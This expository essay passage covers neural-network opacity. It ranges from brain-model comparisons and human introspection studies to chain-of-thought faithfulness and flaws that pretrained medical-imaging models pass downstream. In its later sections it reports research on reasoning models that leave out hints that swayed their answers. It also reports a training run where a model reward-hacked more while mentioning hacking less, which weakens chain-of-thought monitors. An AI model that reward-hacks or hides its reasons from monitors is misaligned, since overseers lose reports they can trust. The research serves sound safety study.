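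Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. In tic-tac-toe, three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable, even though 255,168 games are possible. Nobody knows a compact way to judge how good a Go position is. A player who has learned any short list of rules could still improve a lot by learning the rules it leaves out, and people who write Go manuals have largely failed to put expert play into words. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games of Go, so a rule that eliminates half of them still leaves about 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

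The number of possible games proves little by itself. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger, yet one short rule finds a winning move whenever there is one. Lillicrap and Kording make a better argument, that a network's complexity comes from the many separate facts it has to absorb. A network that knows about balloons, for example, has to absorb that they are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a full description of the network has to list them. Addition does follow from a principle, which helps explain why the small addition network that Nanda and colleagues decoded had a compact description.

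A long description can still be useful. Nobody can reduce an encyclopaedia to a few rules, but a reader can look up one entry. Recent work on labelling neurons suggests that people can read parts of a language model in a similar way. The argument is therefore much stronger against a short theory of a whole network than against explanations of particular behaviours. Lillicrap and Kording wrote before most of this work, and they allowed that someone might find a useful intermediate language for describing networks.

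They expect brains to be just as hard to compress, and advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn instead of the exact connections that result. Artificial networks are easier to study in this way too, because engineers wrote their learning rule, while neuroscientists are still looking for the brain's. But Stein and Raidl's work on learning opacity shows that knowing the rule does not let engineers predict what training will produce.

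### Similarities in learning and vision

Brains and artificial networks both store what they learn across very many connections, and both may learn largely by prediction. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) describes the theory of predictive coding, in which the brain builds its picture of the world by reducing its own prediction errors, even without rewards. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual areas of mice. Most of the changes that occurred when mice learned a task for a reward also occurred in mice that saw the same images without a reward. This is good evidence that the visual cortex learns without labels or rewards, but it does not show that prediction drives the learning.

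To compare a model with a brain, researchers show both the same pictures. They take the model's activations z for each picture and fit a simple formula that predicts the brain's response:

ŷ = Wz + b

Researchers then measure the correlation between a model's predicted responses and the actual responses to new pictures. In 2021, Zhuang and colleagues did this with single neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Konkle and Alvarez (2022) recount in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* that contrastive models predicted the responses about as well as models trained on labels. Predictions were only somewhat worse when the models learned from video shot by cameras on babies' heads.

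Newer studies have examined where the similarity comes from. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. Training raised the average correlation with human brain scans from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best location reached 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 means that the model accounts for about 20% of the variation, and a correlation of 0.09 means under 1%. Noise in the scans lowers the scores, but the match is still far from complete. The order of processing was more alike, since the model's early layers best predicted the brain's early responses and its late layers best predicted the later ones. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) found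 that training a network to predict the next glimpse of a scene also produces representations that align with human visual cortex.

More pretraining will probably not close the gap between models' predictions and brain recordings. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested how well more than 600 vision models predicted eight sets of brain recordings. Predictions improved with more pretraining and then levelled off, and different architectures ended up with similar scores. The amount of brain data used to fit the prediction formula made the largest difference, so a low score may partly reflect a shortage of recordings. They also warn that better prediction does not establish that a model and a brain work in the same way.

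### Images that match only inside the network

Suppose one layer of a network records only the sum of two pixels. The pairs (3, 1) and (0, 4) both give 4, so later layers receive the same value for both. Two different inputs that produce the same response are called metamers. People have them too. For example, a mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow. If a network processed images as people do, any two images that produced the same response in its deep layers should also look like the same kind of object to a person.

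Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this. They recorded the activations f(x) that a natural image x produced at one layer, started from random noise x′, and used gradient descent to change the pixels of x′, with the weights fixed, until they had nearly eliminated the difference

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

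The network then gave both images the same label. When people sorted the new images into 16 categories, they recognised many of those made from early layers but did little better than guessing on those made from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This happened even with networks that were among the best at predicting brain responses. Four self-supervised networks failed in the same way, so training on labels is not the cause. Networks for recognising speech had the same problem with sounds. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to fool it, made the new images easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the network did.

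Metamers show that a network can agree with people about natural images and still ignore differences that people find obvious. They do not show that it will misread an ordinary photograph, because such images would almost never occur by chance. Other networks, like people, often failed to recognise the metamers, which suggests that the differences a network ignores vary from one network to another.

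Later work supports this explanation. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made images that matched a natural one in several networks at once. The images became recognisable when the group consisted of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, probably because these networks had different blind spots. Images made with a group of standard transformers did not become recognisable, so averaging over models does not always solve the problem.

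Models fitted to the same brain areas can still differ in which changes to a picture affect their predictions. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used 80 image classifiers from 15 families to predict brain responses in eight people. They then made 9,000 metamers, which are images designed to produce the same predicted response as an original picture. They measured how much each metamer changed the predicted response, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. The average was 0.09 for models in the family that produced the metamer and 0.41 for the other families.

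In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, under which a model should behave like a person and its internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than one person's brain activity differs from another's.

### Why people are easier to trust

That standard makes sense because human brains have a lot in common. Gokce and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tried a more flexible formula for predicting brain responses. On all six sets of recordings, predictions were better when part of the formula was shared between individuals than when all of it was fitted to each individual separately. People also have similar evolved faculties and similar bodies, with the same need for sleep and fear of injury. A patient who knows nothing about neurons can therefore predict a lot about a doctor, including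 that the doctor will not mistake random noise for a dog.

People have also had a long time to learn how other people go wrong. They know that a tired radiologist is more likely to miss a tumour and that a loan officer may favour a friend, so they have introduced second opinions, limits on working hours and conflict-of-interest rules. They can also ask each other for reasons, though these are not always reliable. None of this makes human judgement transparent, and familiarity can lead people to trust it too much. The fact that doctors are also opaque is therefore not enough to decide how far to trust an opaque model.

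Hospitals have much less experience with networks than with doctors. Few people would have guessed that a skin-lesion classifier might rely on surgical ink, and a second radiologist would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Researchers can test a model far more thoroughly than they could test a doctor, and careful monitoring can build a record of its errors over time. But that record may no longer apply once the developer retrains or replaces the model, whereas most of what people know about how fatigue affects radiologists will also apply to the next one a hospital hires.

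## What people and language models report about their own reasons

A patient can ask a doctor or a language model to explain a decision. Researchers test such explanations by changing something about the situation, confirming that the change affects what people or models choose, and checking whether the explanations mention it. This method can show that an explanation omits something known to matter, but it cannot reveal everything that went into a decision.

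### Causes that people do not name

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked directly. A survey of 378 people choosing between four different nightgowns also found a bias towards the right.

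In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some learned "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

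When asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson checked this against an estimate of how many people each cue had really influenced:

awareness ratio = people who reported an influence / (expected answers with the cue − expected answers without it)

If 16 of 80 people answer "Tide" with the cue and 8 of 80 do so without it, the cue accounts for about eight answers. If four people report its influence, the ratio of reports to influenced answers is 50%. The real ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, far more people reported being influenced than the cue could have influenced, so even those who named the right cause may have been guessing.

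The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the experiment. Half of the "Tide" answers would have occurred without the planted cue, so a student who mentioned her mother's detergent may have named a real cause. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some other factor may often have mattered more than the cue.

People also credit causes that had no effect. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to make one cord swing like a pendulum, and most people found it only after Maier casually set a cord in motion. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even when pressed. Some had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them said the twirling had helped and the real hint had not.

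Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what usually affects people, rather than by observing their own thinking. In one of their experiments, 152 students read a passage from a novel about a baby's death. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib did not change the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose version omitted the description predicted almost the same pattern of effects that the readers reported. An explanation that outsiders can predict this well probably contains little private knowledge.

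### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including everything they reported afterwards, they detected at most 26% of the swaps.

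Participants explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some described a feature that only the face they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". It shows that people can fluently and confidently give a reason that did not guide their choice.

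*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications involving consumer preferences, moral decisions and symptom reports. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can detect a swap without reporting it. The 13% figure may therefore underestimate how often people sense that something is wrong, though they still go on to justify the choice.

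The most dramatic cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to the right half. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The left half had not seen the snow, but he still gave a reason for the shovel, saying it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. According to NEJM Clinician, Gazzaniga proposed that an "interpreter" in the left side of the brain tries to make sense of events, even when its reasons are wrong. Few people have had this operation, so the evidence that healthy people also invent reasons comes mainly from experiments like the card trick.

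### When people report accurately

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in 1984 as "a rich source of data". *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts their position with Nisbett and Wilson's. Ericsson and Simon argued that accuracy depends on what researchers ask and when. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 7 may say "140, plus 28, 168", and a researcher can compare those steps with the person's errors and timing, but the person cannot say how 28 came to mind. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson note that people recall their mother's maiden name at once but have no idea how they did it.

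The two positions are largely compatible. Nisbett and Wilson asked people to explain a response seconds or minutes after giving it, and they acknowledge that their studies do not rule out accurate reports. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They think people will usually be right when a cause is both noticeable and plausible. For example, a loan officer who rejects an application because the applicant's income is below a fixed limit can probably report that reason correctly.

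A loan officer's explanation is less reliable when the applicant made a bad impression. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched a teacher with a European accent behave either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. These students insisted that the accent had made them dislike the teacher, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged the accent.

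### Hints planted in a model's prompt

Many recent language models are "reasoning models", trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. The text reads like a person thinking aloud, and many developers hope it will reveal how the model reached its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether it does in 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions.

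Each model first answered a question normally. Young then added a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had picked it in an earlier conversation, and others presented it as part of the question's metadata, the automated grader's expected answer, or information from a stolen answer key. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint:

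faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

The average was 69.7%, so in about three in ten influenced answers the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint's role. The table shows eight of the models. Its last two columns come from a cruder search for keywords such as "professor" in the reasoning and in the final answer, which is the part a user would normally read.

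| Model | Acknowledges the hint (judge) | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
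| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The other four models scored between 56.3% and 62.8% with the judge. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The type of hint made a large difference. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but the claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%.

A model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the judge put the acknowledgment rate at 53.9%, while a second scoring method that counted any matching phrase put it at 97.3%. Much of this gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Nisbett and Wilson's students similarly remembered the word pairs but explained their answers in other ways.

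The keyword counts show that someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually learn nothing about the hint. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers, but the counts do not establish this, because the answers may be too short to mention much.

These rates are not necessarily fixed properties of the models. Young's hints were more explicit than those in earlier work, which may have made models more likely to mention them. Some answers might also have changed after any addition to the prompt, in which case the hint was not the real cause and leaving it out of the reasoning was not a fault. Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio corrected for such coincidences by subtracting the answers people gave without the cue, but Young's rate does not.

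Planted hints are also unusual in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another sign of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and something other than the arguments may have led the model to answer "yes". Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

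### What models can report about their own activations

Circuit tracing makes it possible to compare a model's explanation with some of the steps inside it. In the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Its training data contain many explanations of that method, so one would expect this answer from a model that had learned how people describe addition. This answer fits Nisbett and Wilson's idea that explanations come from general theories.

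Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can ever report their internal states correctly. The method is to plant a cause directly in the activations. To obtain a direction for "all capitals", for instance, Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for an ordinary prompt. The resulting vector v can then be added to the activations h while the model processes a different text:

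h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

The yes-or-no question matters because a vector for "love" could make a model write "love" when asked what it is thinking about, just as it would make the word more likely anywhere else. Answering "yes" to a question about an unusual thought requires more than making that word more likely. In the clearest cases, the model reported an injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 each detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Lindsey warns that other details in the models' descriptions may be invented.

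In another experiment, which resembles the card trick with photographs, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's response and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model called it intentional. The explanation therefore depended partly on the model's earlier activations, not only on the text. Changing those activations was also enough to make the explanation false.

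In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in only 13.9%. The figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50, so Qwen's actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

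When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then output a likely word instead. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice an effect and invent its content.

Even the detection results need careful interpretation. At one of the settings where the effect looked most genuine, Qwen also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials. Both rates were lower than for the real question, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not fully explain the results. At many other layers, however, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

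*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect vectors injected into their activations but questions whether this is introspection. A network might react to an irregularity in its activations and answer "yes" without representing anything about its own state. The paper also cites a fine-tuned Qwen model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Developers can therefore train the ability, but the training may have created a narrow detector for injected vectors. Detecting a foreign pattern is also much easier than explaining a decision such as refusing a loan, which may depend on thousands of ordinary features.

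### What happens when training penalises the explanation

Training can also change what a model writes about its reasons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. The grader had access to the model's written reasoning, so training could directly affect what the model wrote there.

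During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have thought that the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

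A model can reduce a penalty for mentioning hacks in its reasoning either by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it, and successful hacks still earn a high score. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. One comparison from a small run is not enough to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere, but it is a good reason to avoid penalising what models write in their reasoning.

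People face similar pressure. An employee who loses a bonus for admitting a shortcut may learn not to mention the next one. But an employee who hides a shortcut usually knows about it, whereas leaving a shortcut out of a chain of thought does not establish that the model knows about it.

### What written reasoning is still good for

These results cannot show whether people or models report their reasons more accurately. Nobody in the stockings study mentioned position, while the models acknowledged the hints in most cases, but a hint that states an answer is much easier to notice than a position on a table. Young included a closer equivalent, in which the suggested answer always came first in the list. It changed only 186 answers, too few for the main analysis, and the keyword method could not score it because there was no added text to look for.

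The timing of the explanation also differs. Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained a choice after making it, when the explanation could no longer affect it. A reasoning model writes its reasoning first and then uses that text as input for the answer, so the text can be a cause of the answer even when it leaves out other causes. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. Young cites such experiments on Claude models, in which the answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and much less in others. Researchers cannot run a comparable experiment on a person's private thoughts.

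Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding problems but poor for ruling them out. In OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, a weaker model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of stronger models working on programming tasks and looked for reward hacking. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A developer who finds a plan to fake a test result has a specific claim to check, but finding no such plan is reassuring only if hacks rarely go unmentioned. At the start of Google's run, a monitor that caught every mention would have missed about one hack in nine, and by the end it would have missed more than one in three.

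Developers also need to keep checking whether a model's reasoning is informative. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

For some tasks, developers can make the written steps produce the answer. In Faithful CoT, a method Young describes, a language model translates a question into a program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. Anyone who can read the code can see how the answer follows from it. But the code does not show why the model translated the question that way, and many questions, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray looks malignant, have no obvious translation into code.

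## How hidden flaws pass from one pretrained model into many uses

Most models that classify medical images give a doctor only a diagnosis, without any reasoning, and even a correct diagnosis can rest on irrelevant evidence. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. A model with this flaw answers correctly when an irrelevant cue happens to accompany the right answer, and fails when the cue is absent. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink had this flaw, but the damage was limited to one classifier, whereas a pretrained model can pass its flaws on to every downstream task that uses it.

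### Text printed on X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced one such flaw from a pretrained model to a test for COVID-19. They simulated the early pandemic, when few scans of infected patients existed, by merging two collections of chest X-rays. One held 2,597 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), dated 1992 to 2015, before the disease appeared. The other, a public collection on GitHub, held 535 scans from many sources, 342 with COVID-19 and 193 without. The team turned each scan into a representation with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and their captions, and trained a simple linear classifier on these representations.

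The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on infected and uninfected patients. It classified every NIH scan correctly. On the GitHub scans, however, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients. The test set contained 70 scans without COVID-19, of which 45 came from NIH and 25 from GitHub, so the overall false-positive rate was

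(45 × 0 + 25 × 0.40) / 70 = 0.14

or 14%. The 40% figure amounts to only ten scans, and the true rate for scans like these could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. Even 23% would be a serious problem in a clinic, and someone who did not know where each scan came from could easily have missed it.

### How BiLRP explains a similarity

Most attribution methods explain an answer, such as a diagnosis, but a pretrained model may not yet have a diagnosis to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore used BiLRP, which explains why a model represents two images as similar. If Φ(x) is the representation of image x, the dot product measures the similarity of two images:

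y = Φ(x) · Φ(x′) = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

BiLRP divides y among pairs of image parts, with one part from each image. It extends an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network and divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. BiLRP does this for pairs of neurons. If R(k, k′) is the part of the similarity that comes from neuron k for the first image and neuron k′ for the second, the share of neurons j and j′ in the layer below is

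R(j, j′) = Σₖ,ₖ′ [ z(j, k) z(j′, k′) / Σᵢ,ᵢ′ z(i, k) z(i′, k′) ] R(k, k′)

where z(j, k) is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k. Repeating this step down to the pixels shows which parts of the two images make them similar.

Suppose scan A has the representation (3, 1) and scan B has (2, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. LRP attributes 2.5 of A's first number to printed text and 0.5 to the lungs. It attributes all of B's first number to text, and the second number of each scan to the lungs. The text on the two scans accounts for 2.5 × 2 = 5 of the 7 points. A's lungs paired with B's text add 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the lungs in both scans add the remaining 1 × 1 = 1.

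In the real scans, BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented infected patients as similar largely because of text-like annotations on their X-rays. To find this, the researchers did not need to know where the scans came from or choose a downstream task.

The classifier inherited the problem because its score for a new scan is a weighted sum of similarities to the training scans xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(x) · Φ(xᵢ) + θ

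Training the classifier sets the weights αᵢ and the constant θ. If the similarities mostly reflect annotations, the diagnosis does too. NIH scans tended to have annotations in the upper right corner, which the classifier treated as evidence against COVID-19. Scans of uninfected patients in the GitHub collection had different annotations, so the classifier often labeled those patients as infected.

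PubMedCLIP's high sensitivity to text was a problem because the text in the merged collection happened to match the diagnosis. If every scan had carried the same annotations, the sensitivity would have done little harm. The NIH and GitHub scans also differed in other ways, so the gap in accuracy alone does not prove that text was the only cause.

### How training methods create different flaws

According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. The flaw therefore passed from CLIP through PubMedCLIP to the COVID-19 classifier.

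Kauffmann and colleagues also tested CLIP itself and two other self-supervised image models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. They trained classifiers on each model's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then tested the truck classifiers after adding a text logo to every truck picture, and the fish classifiers only on pictures that contained people. The table gives the accuracy in each case, with a supervised network for comparison.

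| Model | Trucks | Trucks with a logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP lost 4.5 points when every truck had a logo. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of X-ray sources because the researchers changed the cue directly. The flaw makes sense because writing in a picture often helps CLIP match it with its caption. So do faces, which CLIP focused on in the fish pictures.

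SimCLR and Barlow Twins hardly reacted to the logos but focused on the people holding the fish. Both learn by matching two randomly cropped views of the same photograph. A logo in the corner will often be missing from one of the views, while a person in the middle will usually appear in both. The person may be enough to match the views, which leaves little reason to learn about the fish. For the contrastive loss given earlier, which SimCLR uses, the derivative with respect to the partner's similarity score is

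∂L/∂s = −(1 − p)/τ

where p is the fraction inside the logarithm. With τ at 0.5, the derivative is −0.62 when p is 0.69, but only −0.10 when p is 0.95. Once people alone are enough to identify most partners, the training signal for learning anything else is therefore much weaker.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these flaws come more from the training method than from the data. The fish results support this, since SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs. But the supervised network had an advantage because its training labels included these kinds of fish. The case is weaker for CLIP, which learned from a different collection.

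### Better images and more missed defects

The same study found a similar problem in factory inspection, where defects are rare and software usually learns only from pictures of sound products. One detector, D2Neighbors, is not a deep network. Its anomaly score is roughly the squared distance between a new picture x and the closest picture uⱼ of a sound product:

score(x) ≈ minⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

The D2Neighbors detector missed 4% of defects in pictures of bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The researchers then shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths the transitions between pixels. The images were cleaner, but the detector missed 26% of defects.

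An LRP analysis showed that part of the anomaly score came from fine grain in the background. Suppose grain adds 30 to every score, a scratch adds 20, and the alarm sounds above 40. A scratched bottle scores 50 and sets off the alarm. If smoothing halves the effect of the grain, the same bottle scores 35 and passes inspection. Lowering the threshold would fix the problem in this example, but only if someone noticed that the scores had shifted.

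PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses features from a pretrained deep network, also got worse. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85, while the score for D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired both detectors by blurring the images first, which raised the F1 scores under the new conditions to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore. For CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. These repairs were effective and took little effort, but they required finding the flaw first. Removing sensitivity to text would harm a downstream task that requires reading, such as sorting scanned forms, so a repair to the base model may not suit all its users.

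### Hospital signatures in tissue samples

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue, which many laboratories now scan. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so a slide also contains clues about where it came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly pretrained pathology models encode these clues. For each of 2,000 image patches, they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations and calculated

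robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

with both counts added up over all patches. If an average patch had 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same hospital, the index would be 0.75. Of the ten pathology foundation models they tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, less than the 0.84 of its predecessor, Phikon. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from Phikon-v2's representations with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

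Encoding the hospital is not necessarily a flaw, since images from different hospitals do differ. To test whether it caused errors, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. They used samples of two cancer types from five hospitals, so if the hospital had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours should have come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

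Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended this work to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It uses a revised index that counts only the neighbours that separate biology from hospital:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours that have the same biology but come from another hospital, and OS counts those that have different biology but come from the same hospital. On this scale, 1 is a perfect score. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for ten unmodified models, from 0.47 for Phikon-v2 to 0.89 for GenBio-PathFM.

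In one case BIFOLD describes, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. Some of the researchers behind the PathoROB benchmark work at Aignostics, a company that uses it to promote its own model, Atlas 2, but other groups have found the same weakness.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that an average can hide vulnerable patients. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images from breast-cancer patients, the revised index used only 10% to 46% of the images, depending on the model, because the others had no informative neighbours. Grisi and colleagues instead scored every image by comparing its distance to the nearest matches for biology with its distance to the nearest matches for hospital.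 The hospital had at least as much influence as the biology for 9.2% of images in GenBio-PathFM, 12.9% in Virchow2 and 99.3% in Hibou-L. The figure for DINOv2-B, a self-supervised model trained on ordinary photographs, was 34.5%. This was better than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although DINOv2-B was slightly worse than all of them at distinguishing tumours from normal tissue.

### Whether self-supervision is to blame

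Self-supervised training uses no labels to indicate that a cell's shape matters for diagnosis and a scanner's colour balance does not. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, tested whether this is why pathology models encode which hospital an image came from. They trained two small networks with the same architecture on the same images, one by self-supervision and the other with cancer-type labels. They then tried to identify the hospital from each network's representations of cancers left out of training. With lung samples from 12 hospitals, accuracy was 79.3% for the self-supervised network and 68.4% for the supervised one. With kidney samples from eight hospitals, it was 88.0% and 80.9%.

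Self-supervision seems to increase hospital information, and labels remove only a little of it. The experiment is well controlled but compares only one pair of small networks.

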